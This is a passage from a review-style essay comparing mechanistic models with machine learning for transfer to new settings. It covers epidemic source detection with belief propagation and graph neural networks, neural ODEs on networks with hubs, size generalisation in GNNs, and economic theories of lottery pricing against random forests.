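The likely reason is that a close match becomes much easier to find. An 82-person village has 3⁸², or about 10³⁹, possible snapshots, so a simulation almost never reproduces a large outbreak exactly. If only eight people are visible, there are 6,561 possible snapshots. Partial matching then comes close to counting exact matches, which would give the right probabilities with enough simulations. (The estimator doesn't distinguish infected from recovered people, so it can't get all the way there.)

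The three methods that multiply separate probabilities became much less accurate when a few states were hidden, but partly recovered when most were hidden, on every network except the baboon network.

In a real outbreak, the pattern of missing data may be informative, as Zhan and colleagues note, for example because people with symptoms are tested first. Belief propagation would then need a model of testing, and the GNN would need training simulations that include testing.

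### Wrong parameters

In practice nobody knows β, μ or the start date exactly, so Brack and colleagues gave the methods one wrong value at a time. The errors in β and μ changed the reproduction number from 2.0 to about 1.9 or 2.1, and the start date was off by up to 8–10% of the outbreak's length. The ranking of the methods barely changed. Even with a wrong value, belief propagation or the GNN often beat other methods that had the right ones. Only a wrong start date in the Malawi and office networks clearly hurt both.

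For the baboons, the lowest value of μ was effectively zero, so the model did not allow recovery. It gave zero probability to every history that ended with a recovered animal, so belief propagation had no sensible basis for ranking sources when a recovered animal was observed. The GNN had seen no recovered animals in training but still produced usable rankings.

These are small errors, and the spreading model itself was always right. The experiment doesn't show how either method would perform on a disease that spreads in some other way, or on complex contagion.

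Sterchi and colleagues tested larger errors on networks without timing. They drew the length of each training outbreak at random between zero and four times the true length. Accuracy fell on all six networks for nearly every method, but their GNN stayed ahead of the two simulation-based alternatives. They also trained the GNN on a range of infection rates, 95% of which lay between about a quarter and four times the true rate, and it mostly lost little accuracy. A learner can thus handle an unknown parameter by training on many values of it.

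Explicit inference can also be used when the spreading parameters are unknown. In *The zero-patient problem with noisy observations*, Altarelli, Braunstein and colleagues (2014) extended belief propagation to estimate these parameters along with the source, from a single incomplete snapshot that could contain false test results. Nobody has yet compared explicit inference with a trained network on the same outbreaks with parameters this uncertain.

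### What each method costs to run

On the Copenhagen network, belief propagation took about 25 seconds for one snapshot, while training the GNN took roughly ten hours. For the roughly 10,000 test snapshots, belief propagation took 69 hours and the trained GNN a few minutes. At these speeds, the GNN takes less total time, including training, once there are more than about 1,440 snapshots from the same network. The comparison is rough because the GNN ran on a graphics card and belief propagation on ordinary processors.

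A health authority usually has to trace one or a few outbreaks on a network that changes as people's contacts change. Brack and colleagues recommend belief propagation for those cases and the GNN for repeated use on one network. They tested neither on networks of a hundred thousand people or more, the scale many public health applications would need.

### The earlier finding that GNNs win

Before this comparison, the evidence seemed to favour GNNs. Sterchi and colleagues tested four GNNs on six static networks, using 500 simulated outbreaks per person. On a karate club network of 34 people, the best GNN had a top-5 accuracy of 72.9%, against 65.6% for Monte Carlo mean-field and 60.7% for the soft margin estimator. On a high school network of 327 people, the lead was much smaller, at 48.1% against 46.4% and 46.1%. They set out to challenge the idea that GNNs solve this problem, but concluded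 that GNNs are remarkably effective at it.

Their review describes belief propagation, but their experiments leave it out. Brack and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the earlier study, write that to their knowledge no previous study of GNNs for source detection had compared GNNs with belief propagation. One of the methods the GNNs beat was overconfident by construction, and the other needs far more simulations than it got. The new results don't overturn the earlier ones, since the Backtracking Network also beat both methods on most networks. But the claim that GNNs outperform explicit inference in general depended on leaving out belief propagation, the strongest form of explicit inference.

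*A Bayesian generative neural network framework for epidemic inference problems* (2021) had already compared belief propagation with a different kind of neural network, which learned to generate possible histories of an outbreak according to their probability given the snapshot. On a hospital's contact network, it identified the source in 74 of 100 simulated outbreaks, compared with 54 for belief propagation and 35 for the soft margin estimator. Because this network learns to sample from explicit probabilities, it is closer to a hybrid model than to the Backtracking Network. Its better results suggest that learning can help when the mechanism is known but the calculation limits accuracy.

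Sterchi and colleagues also tested the methods on a real outbreak, the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in Mexico. They trained a GNN on simulated outbreaks over the world's airline connections and applied it to the list of affected countries at successive weeks. For the first 19 weeks, it ranked Mexico higher than the two simulation-based methods did. After that, the soft margin estimator did better. At week 12, all three methods favored Central America and its surroundings, but the simulation-based ones put nearly all their probability on El Salvador. The GNN performed this well even though its training simulations were fairly crude, with no recovery and flight data from 2014. The test covered only one pandemic and again left out belief propagation.

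### Has anyone tested a trained network elsewhere?

Brack and colleagues trained the GNN separately for each contact network and tested it on new outbreaks in the same network, so its scores don't measure how well it transfers to other networks.

Belief propagation has no trained weights to transfer, so you can apply it to the same disease on another network by replacing the list of contacts and keeping β and μ. Brack and colleagues used the same settings on all eight networks, and the results show that one procedure works on very different networks, but it always had the correct parameters. The low scores in Malawi show that its accuracy depends on the network even when its assumptions are right.

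Of the GNN studies that Sterchi and colleagues reviewed, only Haddad and Figueiredo's *Detecting Multiple Epidemic Sources in Network Epidemics Using Graph Neural Networks* used potentially different networks for training and testing. The task is to find several sources at once, given the number of sources. The inputs for each person include the share of people infected within one step, two steps and so on. These shares can be computed on any network and don't depend on who the individuals are, which makes transfer more plausible, much as the loop measurement did for classifying contagions. Haddad and Figueiredo report trade-offs that differ across networks and scenarios, and better results than earlier methods wherever a direct comparison was possible.

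Sterchi and colleagues benchmarked this design, but they removed the extra inputs and trained it separately on each network, so their results for it don't measure transfer either. In a November 2026 survey of the field, Zhan and colleagues still list transfer across networks as an unresolved problem.

The data from Brack and colleagues could be used to compare the two approaches directly. One could train a GNN on seven of the eight networks, then run both it and belief propagation on snapshots from the eighth. The Backtracking Network would first have to be changed to accept records of different lengths. Its input has an entry for every time step, so a model trained on a 12-day record can't accept a 21-day one.

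## Can a learned model of network dynamics be reused on a new network?

A learned model of network dynamics can be reused on a new network, often with little loss of accuracy, as long as the new network's nodes stay within the range of states in the training data. This condition tends to fail on large networks with *hubs*, nodes with far more neighbours than average. The GNN for source detection needed separate training on each contact network. A model of network dynamics is easier to reuse because it learns the rule by which each node changes in response to its neighbours.

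### Learning the rule for a single node

Take a set of towns linked by travel, where x_i is the share of town i's population that is infected. Many models of change on networks have the form

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=f(x_i)+\sum_j A_{ij}\,g(x_i,x_j).$$

Here f is what happens in a town without neighbours, g is what each neighbour adds, and A_ij is 1 if towns i and j are linked. In the *SIS model*, where people can catch the disease again after recovering, f is −μx_i and g is β(1 − x_i)x_j. Suppose μ is 0.5 and β is 0.1 per week. If a town is 20% infected and has four neighbours that are each 50% infected, its infected share rises at a rate of 6 percentage points a week. With twenty such neighbours, the rate is 70 points a week.

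If f and g are unknown, small neural networks can take their place. These can be trained to predict each node's rate of change, or adjusted until running the equation forward in time reproduces recorded histories. An equation with learned parts is called a *neural ordinary differential equation* (neural ODE). Neither f nor g refers to a particular network, so both can be kept when A is replaced with the map of a new network.

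This form also avoids the decision tree's problem with twenty adopting contacts. The number of neighbours changes only how many terms are added, and the addition isn't learned. In the example, g receives the same two values, 0.2 and 0.5, whether it is applied four times or twenty. However, this form assumes that the neighbours' effects add up, which isn't true of threshold contagion.

### Networks of other sizes and densities

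*Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics* (Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin, 2024) sets out three assumptions that the architecture should respect. It should keep a node's own dynamics separate from its neighbours' influence. It should let influence cross only one link at a time, whereas stacked GNN layers let an effect cross several links instantly. It should also be able to multiply the states of two neighbouring nodes, as the infection term does. A neural network built this way generalised much better than five standard GNN designs, and those designs improved when reduced to a single layer.

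The training data came from simulations of heat diffusion, the SIS model and three models from biochemistry, gene regulation and population dynamics. The training network had 100 nodes with about ten neighbours each, linked at random. Errors in the predicted rates of change were below 3% for all five systems. They stayed below 3% on a network with about sixty neighbours per node, although the error for the SIS model tripled, from 0.29% to 0.87%. Across networks of varying size and density, the error was not correlated with size or density.

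This test is easier than it sounds because each prediction covered only one moment. The states on both networks were also random numbers between 0 and 1, so the learned functions received inputs like those they were trained on. Forecasts are harder because small errors accumulate. To test forecasts, Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin trained models on histories from a ten-node network and ran them on one with 15 nodes. Depending on the system, the error over a whole forecast was 0.1% to 4.0% on the old network and 0.2% to 5.1% on the new one. But the average number of neighbours was almost the same on both (4.5 and 4.2), so the forecasting test changed little besides the size of the network.

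They also propose a way to judge whether to trust a prediction when the right answer is unknown. They train many copies of the model, each on a different resampling of the training data, and measure how much the copies' predictions for a node vary. They reject the prediction if this variance is higher than 95% of the variances found on the training data.

As the starting states moved away from the training range, the errors grew and the test rejected more predictions. In simulated activity of a roundworm's 279 neurons, the test accepted most of an accurate forecast for one neuron and rejected most of another neuron's forecast, which went wrong after the first cycle. However, it gave low confidence to accurate-looking forecasts for two of the five simpler systems. Accepting a wrong forecast is more dangerous, and this can happen because the test measures only disagreement between copies. Copies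 that share a wrong assumption can give the same wrong forecast and pass.

### Hubs push nodes into unfamiliar states

Many real networks have large hubs, which random networks like these lack. Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, varied the hubs. They trained each neural ODE on a single network of 64 nodes and tested it on networks of up to 8,192. Every network averaged ten neighbours per node. The architecture had the same form as the true equations, so they describe their results as a best case.

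When nodes had fairly similar numbers of neighbours, the error hardly grew with network size for any of the five systems. On networks with large hubs, the error grew noticeably for most systems but stayed low for the SIS model.

Laber and colleagues attribute the difference to how a node's state depends on its number of neighbours. In their model of population growth, a node's state x grows at a rate of √x_j for each neighbour j and shrinks at a rate of x²/2. A node with ten neighbours at its own level settles at about 7. A hub with 1,000 neighbours at that level settles at about 74. A node in a 64-node training network can have at most 63 neighbours, which would put it at about 18, so the learned functions have to extrapolate to predict the hub's state. In the SIS model, the state is the infected share of a town's population, which can't exceed 1 however many neighbours the town has.

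A fully specified equation would still have an advantage here, because someone who knows that losses grow with the square of x can calculate them at 74 as easily as at 7. The neural network has learned the curve only over the range it was trained on. Getting the form of the interactions right was enough for the SIS model but not for population growth.

The same study tested models trained on networks with moderate hubs and clustering on other kinds of networks. On networks of the same size, the models did as well or better when there were fewer hubs and less clustering, and worse when there were more hubs and more clustering. On networks of 8,192 nodes, more hubs sometimes made them fail drastically. In the long run, the learned models always settled into a stable state, as the true systems do, but on networks with large hubs it was often the wrong one.

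When Laber and colleagues removed some nodes and their links from the model's input, the error for the remaining nodes rose, in some cases after only ten of the 8,192 nodes were removed. The true equations would also become less accurate, because running them on the visible part of a network treats hidden neighbours as absent. Marginalising over the hidden states to correct for this would require a model of how many hidden neighbours each node has.

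A learned rule can help even when none of the network's links are known. The method in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) learns the links and the dynamics separately. The researchers learned the dynamics of simulated neurons on random networks, then froze the learned dynamics and used them to infer the links of networks with hubs. On a ten-node network, this ranked every real link above every absent one (an AUC of 1.00), compared with an AUC of 0.79 when everything was trained from scratch. On 100 nodes, training from scratch already reached 0.98, so reuse could add little. In *GraphGLOW* (2023), Zhao, Wu and colleagues instead reused a component that improves a network's links and trained a new GNN on each target network.

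### Why ordinary GNNs fail on larger networks

A general GNN is more flexible than the equation above because it passes the sum over a node's neighbours to further layers, which can respond to an unfamiliar sum in any way. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) works out the consequences.

A node's *d-pattern* is the information that can reach it through d layers of a graph neural network (GNN). If all nodes start out alike, the 1-pattern is the number of neighbours, and the 2-pattern adds the neighbours' own numbers of neighbours. A GNN with d layers must give the same output to any two nodes with the same d-pattern. But a GNN with d + 2 layers can be given weights that produce any desired output for each d-pattern independently. So if every large network contains a d-pattern that is absent from the small ones, some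 weights solve the task perfectly on small networks and are arbitrarily wrong on large ones.

For example, a GNN can count the links in a network of any size by adding up every node's number of neighbours and halving the total. Another GNN can do the same for nodes with up to 20 neighbours but return nonsense for the rest. If no node in the training data has more than 20 neighbours, the data can't distinguish the two GNNs, which is McCormick's argument about bumps applied to networks.

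Training doesn't necessarily find such weights even when they exist, so Yehudai and colleagues tested whether it does. They labelled random networks with the output of a fixed GNN and trained a second GNN to reproduce the labels, which guaranteed that a solution for all sizes existed. The training networks had 40 to 50 nodes. When larger test networks kept the same chance of a link between any two nodes, the number of neighbours grew with size and the predictions got worse. When they lowered that chance to keep the number of neighbours constant, the predictions were much better on equally large networks, so local structure mattered more than size itself.

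On seven real collections of molecules, proteins and social networks, a graph neural network (GNN) was trained on the smallest half of the networks and tested on the largest tenth. Accuracy averaged 70.0% on small networks held back from training and 63.5% on large ones, although two collections showed no drop. Pretraining the GNN to describe the local patterns of large networks, which needs no labels, raised average accuracy on the large networks to 67.5%.

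Later results fit this account. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), GNNs trained on networks of 50 to 200 nodes were tested on networks of up to 700. They generally did only about 2% worse at assigning nodes to communities, which depends on local information. GIN, a standard GNN, could count the triangles in a whole network at the training sizes but failed on larger networks, while two designs with more global components kept working.

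### Recognising patterns from the training data

A GNN can also do well on new networks because they contain parts it saw in training. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) reports this for PATTERN, a benchmark that at least 37 papers have used since 2024. Each graph in the benchmark is a random host network with a smaller network, the pattern, planted in it, and the task is to label the pattern's nodes. The benchmark's designers drew 100 patterns and planted each in 100 training graphs and 20 test graphs.

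The researchers retrained five published GNNs and tested them on the official graphs and on new graphs with unseen patterns. They compared the GNNs with logistic regression on counts of the nodes and links within two steps of each node. They also ran a lookup that copies patterns from the training labels, and an explicit inference method that is given the benchmark's procedure for generating graphs but not the patterns it uses. The accuracy scores give the pattern and host classes equal weight, so labelling every node as host scores 50%.

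| Predictor | Official test | Unseen patterns |
|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| GRIT | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| CKGConv | 88.5% | 84.5% |
| GRASS | 90.4% | 81.9% |
| PPGT | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| Explicit inference | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Lookup of training patterns | 96.6% | 50.6% |

The two GNNs with the best official scores had the worst scores on unseen patterns. Each lost 8.1 points even when the new patterns were the same size as the old ones. The regression's score did not drop measurably because it relies on pattern nodes linking to the host at a higher rate than host nodes link to one another, which is true of every pattern. A node's number of neighbours and the size of the graph are enough to score 85.2% on the official test.

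The regression is simpler than the GNNs, but that alone doesn't explain the result, since GatedGCN-PE is also a GNN and lost only 0.4 points at matched sizes. The training data made a large difference. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi retrained CKGConv with a different pattern in every graph, it scored about as well as explicit inference on both reused and unseen patterns. The varied training removed both its dependence on particular patterns and its extra accuracy on the official test.

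### Building in equations for traffic and flu

Some researchers supply the equations themselves and use training only to fit the parameters. In *Incorporating Domain Differential Equations into Graph Convolutional Networks to Lower Generalization Discrepancy*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for traffic speeds and flu, and proved a theorem about when the approach should help.

They split each change into two parts. F depends on the current state of a place and its immediate neighbours, and stays the same in every system. G depends on past states and distant places, and differs between systems, as weekday and weekend travel do. The theorem compares predictors that learn F alone with predictors that learn F + G. It measures each class by its *discrepancy*, the largest gap between old and new error among its well-trained predictors:

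$$\text{disc}=\sup_h\,\big|\,\text{error}_{\text{old}}(h)-\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h)\,\big|.$$

The discrepancy for F alone is never larger if each class contains a predictor that exactly matches what it is meant to learn, the effects of G in the old system are symmetric around zero, and the error measure satisfies the triangle inequality, as the average absolute error does. The journal version, *On the generalization discrepancy of spatiotemporal dynamics-informed graph convolutional networks* (2024), extends the result to squared error if G's effects in the two systems are unrelated or opposed and the training error meets a further condition.

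But a small discrepancy doesn't imply a small error. Suppose distant roads change speeds by 10 km/h on weekdays, up or down equally often, and by 8 km/h in the same direction as on weekdays at weekends. A predictor that has learned F + G is exact on weekdays and off by 2 km/h at weekends. One with F alone is off by 10 km/h on weekdays and 8 km/h at weekends. Both have a discrepancy of 2 km/h, but at weekends the error with F alone is four times as large. If the weekend effects are instead 10 km/h in the opposite direction, F + G is off by 20 km/h at weekends and F alone by 10 km/h. Leaving out G reduces the error on the new system when G changes a lot between systems.

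The proof doesn't require knowing the equation for F either. The same theorem applies to a flexible learner that can represent F and receives only the current states of neighbouring places, because the guarantee comes from leaving out unstable inputs.

In the traffic experiments, Sun and colleagues trained on four-hour windows from weekdays and tested on weekend hours, using road sensors in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle. Their model uses equations to predict a sensor's next speed from the differences between its current speed and its neighbours'. It generally had lower errors than five published neural networks, and its errors hardly depended on which hours it had trained on. There were exceptions in each region, such as the morning rush hour in Los Angeles, where one of those networks did best when trained on about 60 weekdays. The competing networks were designed to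 use an hour of past speeds, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the equations from the benefit of ignoring past speeds.

For flu, the researchers trained on summer and winter data and tested on spring and autumn data. The table gives the average absolute error in the number of cases, with the reported spread.

| Data | Model with epidemic equations | Cola-GNN | EpiGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
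| Japan, by prefecture | 342 ± 22 | 356 ± 21 | 466 ± 24 |
| United States, by state | 41 ± 4 | 46 ± 3 | 66 ± 6 |

Sun and colleagues' model outperforms EpiGNN by a large margin. Its margin over Cola-GNN is 4% in Japan and 11% in the United States, which they concede is not significant. Their model needs only the latest case count and an estimate of how many people are still susceptible, whereas the other two use twenty weeks of counts.

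None of these tests moves a model to another network. Both equation-based models have a separate weight for each link, so the Los Angeles model has about 880 parameters tied to particular stretches of road and would need refitting for Seattle. The neural ODEs assume less about the equations but are easier to move because they use the same functions for every node and link.

### Learning from many networks

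Ecologists rarely observe every interaction between the species they study, so a model that transfers from one network to another would be useful to them. In *Inductive link prediction boosts data availability and enables cross-community link prediction*, Biton, Puzis and Pilosof collected 538 networks that link plants to pollinators, seed dispersers or herbivores, or hosts to parasites. They trained a random forest on some of the networks, hid 20% of the links in others, and used the forest to predict which pairs of species interact.

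The forest had an average balanced accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.57 for methods that learn from one network at a time and 0.5 for guessing. One of the methods it beat assumes that species interact when their traits match, and estimates those traits from the known links. A forest trained on a single network was better at recognising absent links but found far fewer of the real ones. A flexible learner with no ecological mechanism therefore did better by learning from other networks, as the rival claim predicts.

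This is partly because the forest uses properties that anyone can calculate for any network, such as how many partners a species has. Properties related to the number of partners mattered most. Calculating these properties requires knowing part of the new network. The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because some links counted as absent may be real interactions that nobody has observed.

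With the number of training networks held equal, training on a mixture of all four types gave worse predictions than training on the type being predicted, although Biton and colleagues had expected the mixture to do best. The mixture gave better predictions when it left out the plant–pollinator networks, which have the fewest links for their size. Only host–parasite networks were clearly easiest to predict from their own type; for the others, training on a different type could work as well or better.

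*Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) found a similar limit when the dynamics varied. The task was to reconstruct the steady state of a whole network from a few monitored nodes, for 17 kinds of dynamics. Eleven were similar enough that a model trained on ten of them could reconstruct steady states under the eleventh. Adding the other six to the training data made the reconstructions worse.

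## Do theories of human choice transfer better than machine learning?

Theories of human choice transfer more reliably than machine learning when people in the new setting face different choices from those in the training data, but the two approaches do about equally well when only the people differ. The main evidence is a comparison across 44 pools of experimental subjects, reported in Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, and conducted jointly with Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei and Annie Liang.

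The subjects put a price on lotteries that each pay one of two prizes with known probabilities. A subject's *certainty equivalent* is the sure sum he or she values as much as the lottery. For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A predictor has to guess this sum from the two prizes and their probabilities.

### Two theories of what a lottery is worth

*Expected utility* theory assumes that people care about the average usefulness of the money they might get, and that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. In the version that Wu and the co-authors tested, a gain of z dollars has utility

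$$v(z)=\frac{z^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta},$$

and the certainty equivalent is the sum whose utility equals the lottery's average utility. The single parameter η measures dislike of risk. With η = 0, a 50% chance of $10 is worth $5, its average payout. With η = 0.42, it is worth about $3.

*Cumulative prospect theory* adds that people distort probabilities and can treat losses differently from gains. A lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise has the value

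$$w(p)\,v(z_1)+(1-w(p))\,v(z_2),\qquad w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

Here v(z) is z^α for a gain and −(−z)^β for a loss, so the theory has four parameters. When α and β are below 1, each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. When γ is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and δ raises or lowers the weight on the larger prize. If γ is 0.5 and the other parameters are 1, a 1% chance of $100 is worth about $9 instead of $1, and a 99% chance is worth about $91 instead of $99.

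Once its parameters are fixed, each theory gives a price for every possible lottery. The researchers compared both theories with a random forest and with *kernel regression*, a flexible method that predicts mostly from the training lotteries most similar to the new one.

### Measuring what a model loses when it moves

Write e(f, B) for the average error of predictor f on subject pool B, and f_A for a model fitted on pool A. The *transfer error* from A to B is e(f_A, B). Two ratios put it in context:

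$$\text{transfer deterioration}=\frac{e(f_A,B)}{e(f_B,B)},\qquad \text{normalised transfer error}=\frac{e(f_A,B)}{\min_m e(f^m_B,B)}.$$

The first compares the transferred model with the same model refitted on B. The second compares it with whichever model m in the study fits B best. (Wu now calls the second ratio "transfer shortfall".)

Suppose prospect theory fitted in France is off by $6 on a pool in Japan. When both models are fitted to the Japanese data, prospect theory is off by $5 and a random forest by $4. The transfer error is $6, the deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2 and the normalised error is 6/4 = 1.5. The ratios are useful because some pools are harder to predict than others. If people give very different prices for the same lottery, every model has a large error in dollars.

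The researchers fitted each model on one pool at a time and tested it on each of the other 43, which gave 1,892 errors per model. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a *forecast interval* for the next transfer, from a randomly chosen pool to one nobody has seen. They prove that it contains the new error with probability at least

$$(2\times 0.95-1)\times\tfrac{43}{45}=0.86,$$

provided that the new pool is like a random draw from the same population of pools. Earlier versions of the work described these as 81% intervals. The limits have not changed, but the guarantee is now stronger.

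### Better at home, worse away

Within a single pool, the flexible learners were slightly more accurate. Each had a lower error on held-back answers than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

The order changed when the models moved to another pool. The table gives the 86% intervals, with transfer errors in dollars.

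| Model | Transfer deterioration | Normalised transfer error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.00–1.30 | 1.04–2.14 | 2.56–16.41 |
| Prospect theory | 1.00–1.82 | 1.02–2.62 | 2.46–15.99 |
| Random forest | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 | 2.71–31.39 |
| Kernel regression | 1.01–5.29 | 1.02–5.33 | 2.75–33.62 |

The lower limits are nearly the same, so every model transfers well between some pairs of pools. The forest even beat prospect theory in about 35% of transfers, though rarely by much. Its failures were much worse, and in one case its error was almost 33 times prospect theory's.

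Expected utility performed worst of the four models within pools, but it has the lowest upper limit on the normalised error. How well a model fits a familiar pool is evidently a poor guide to how safely it can be applied to a new one.

These results held up under several checks. Treating each of the 14 source papers as one system gave a similar ranking, which matters because 30 of the 44 pools come from a single international study. Another check allowed the new pool to come from a different population by weighting some pools more than others. Prospect theory's worst-case upper limit stayed at or below the forest's however unequal the weights were. Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the forest's interval considerably, which gives some support to the rival claim about broad training data, but the theories still transferred better.

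### The same lotteries for different people

The forest's poor transfer does not seem to come mainly from learning quirks of its training subjects, such as a fondness for certain digits, that other people don't share. The international study allows a test of this, because subjects in its 30 countries priced nearly the same 28 lotteries. If quirks were the main problem, the forest should have transferred badly between these countries too. But when the researchers repeated the comparison using only those 30 pools, the models' intervals for the transfer error were indistinguishable, and the gaps on the two ratios were much smaller.

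They then divided the same data by lottery. For each of 24 lotteries, they combined the answers from all countries, then fitted the models to one lottery and used them to predict the answers for another. The theories' advantage was larger than in the main comparison. This is a very hard test for a forest, because with only one training lottery it has no differences between lotteries to learn from and can only return the average answer. But the theories kept their advantage when the models were trained on three or five lotteries.

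Wu illustrates the difference with a 50% chance of $10 that people in the training data value at $3. Expected utility fits this with η ≈ 0.42, and a decision tree fits it by always predicting $3. (Wu gives η as 0.64, but that would imply a value of about $1.46.) If new people value the same lottery at $4, both models are off by $1. Now suppose the lottery changes instead, paying $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts $10.87, while the tree still predicts $3. Under this covariate shift, the tree repeats an answer from the edge of its data, as it did with twenty adopting contacts.

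The lotteries alone also give a good indication of which model will do better. The researchers tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's from facts such as the average prize in the two pools, without using anybody's answers. This cut the squared error of the prediction by 70% compared with always guessing the average ratio. The most informative fact was whether the larger prize varied in the training lotteries. It was constant within each of three pools, and in the 129 transfers from those pools, the forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times in the rest.

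Only about 95 transfers lie above the 95th percentile, so those three pools could account for much of the forest's upper limit of 6.42. A researcher who checked for such narrow training data would avoid many of the worst failures. Even so, the ratio in the remaining transfers is 1.43, which reverses the forest's small lead within pools.

Prospect theory can fit many patterns of behaviour, so its advantage doesn't come from ruling most of them out. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure of how restrictive a theory is. Researchers generate random patterns of prices, fit the theory to each as closely as possible, and divide its average error by that of a crude baseline. A score of 0 means the theory can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28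 for two-prize lotteries, and Liang concludes that its good fit to such lotteries may partly reflect flexibility. The transfer results are better evidence for the theory, because its parameters were estimated on data from other people and often from other lotteries.

### School subsidies in Mexico and Morocco

The choices in a lottery experiment differ greatly from the decisions that economists advise on. To predict how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried locally, economists often use *structural models*, which describe the options open to a person or family and estimate the preferences behind their choices. Liang and Wu both cite a study of school subsidies as evidence that such models give better advice in new places than flexible learners do, but the results in the study's July 2019 draft are more mixed.

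*Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) considers a planner who must choose which Moroccan children should be eligible for payments if they attend school. The planner has the full results of an experiment in Mexico, but knows only how Moroccan families behave without payments. An experiment in Morocco then shows how good each recommended choice of children was.

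Payments go to every eligible child who attends, including those who would have attended anyway. For children aged ten and over, the cost of paying one child is worth 0.15 of a year's enrolment. The planner should therefore pay only if 0.85 times the chance of attending with the payment is at least the chance of attending without it. If 60% of a group attend without the payment, it must raise attendance to about 71%. If 90% already attend, even full attendance would not justify the payment.

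The study compared four ways of predicting who would respond.

| Method | Basis of its predictions | Result in Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Averages by age and sex | Effects in the Mexican experiment | Among the best two |
| Causal forest | Effects in the Mexican experiment, by many traits of the child and household | Significantly worse than the simple averages |
| Flexible structural model | Choices of unpaid Moroccan families | Slightly better than paying for all children |
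| Dynamic structural model with fixed equations | Estimated preferences about schooling over time | Among the best two |

The flexible structural model can predict the effect of a school grant using data from families who never received one. Take a family with an income of 100 whose child could earn 30 by working. With a grant of 10 for attending school, the family has 110 if the child attends, and gives up only 20 compared with sending the child to work. It should therefore behave like a family without a grant that has an income of 110 and a child who could earn 20. But Gechter and colleagues estimated the link between income, wages and attendance with a very flexible curve, which they think made the predictions too volatile.

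The causal forest failed for another reason. It made more children eligible than the simple averages did and raised enrolment by one more percentage point, but the extra payments cost more than the added enrolment was worth. Gechter and colleagues call this "contextual overfitting", meaning that the forest found differences between children that may have depended on how Mexico ran its programme.

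Both flexible methods did badly, although one used economic theory and the other did not. One of the two successful methods also used economic theory, while the other, averages by age and sex, contains no theory of how families decide. In this case, restricting the model seems to have mattered more than basing it on economics. Gechter and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the results cover only one pair of countries from the seven settings for which the team had assembled data.

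### Theories also fail on unfamiliar choices

A model written as an equation can still fail on new inputs. Liang describes a case from game theory, where subjects play simple games against each other. The *Level-1* model assumes that each player picks the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who moves at random. It predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to recognise games in which the model was likely to fail, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. The model predicted their choices poorly.

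In a related analysis, the two economists used machine learning to improve the Level-1 model. With a flexible learner, they found games that the learner predicted correctly and the model did not, then examined those games themselves and noticed that players were avoiding risky payoffs. Adding risk aversion made the model as accurate as the learner on the existing data, and the revised model also predicted play well in other games.

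A theory's prediction error also depends on the task. Liang reports that economic models predict certainty equivalents nearly as well as flexible learners do for lotteries with two or three outcomes, but fall far short when the probabilities are unknown or when people play an unfamiliar game for the first time. A theory with a large error in the setting where it was fitted is less useful in a new setting, even if it loses little accuracy between the two.

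### Combining behavioural theory with learning

Researchers can combine behavioural theories with machine learning. Plonsky and colleagues organised a prediction tournament, reported in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019). The most accurate approach gave a machine-learning program the predictions of behavioural theories as extra inputs. The most useful theory was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which assumes that people combine an estimate of each option's average payoff with a handful of outcomes they imagine.

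They also compared BEAST with two versions of prospect theory and two other decision models, using 182 choice problems for training and 48 for testing. With BEAST as its only behavioural input, the learner predicted about as well as the average choice of 17 other people facing the same problem would have. The comparison is slightly uneven because they had also fitted BEAST to choices made after feedback and to choices with unknown odds. When data are limited, they advise starting with the theory that predicts best and building the learner on top of it.

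The tournament's test problems resembled its training problems, so its results aren't evidence about transfer to a new system. Wu and co-authors did not test such hybrid models either, and leave that to future work.

Another kind of hybrid keeps the theory's formula but learns its curves. As Liang recounts, Peterson and colleagues used a neural network to learn the shapes of v and w in prospect theory from choices between lotteries. This version predicted better than the usual versions with fixed curves, which suggests that some of the theory's errors come from the equations economists chose for convenience.

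A theory can also supply training data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network that learns first from artificial data generated by a structural model and then from real data. It predicted the prices of options (rights to buy or sell an asset at a set price) much better than either the structural model or a network trained only on real data. The structural model could be useful even if it was partly wrong, because training on real data could correct errors the network had learned from it.

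The same approach was less successful in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), where people chose between lotteries described in words instead of numbers. The researchers trained language models first on 20,000 artificial choices labelled by BEAST and then on human choices. They also tried a regression on features inspired by BEAST. Language models trained directly on the human choices did better than both. BEAST was built for numerical payoffs and probabilities, so it may have been less useful for lotteries described in words.

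### One language model for 160 experiments

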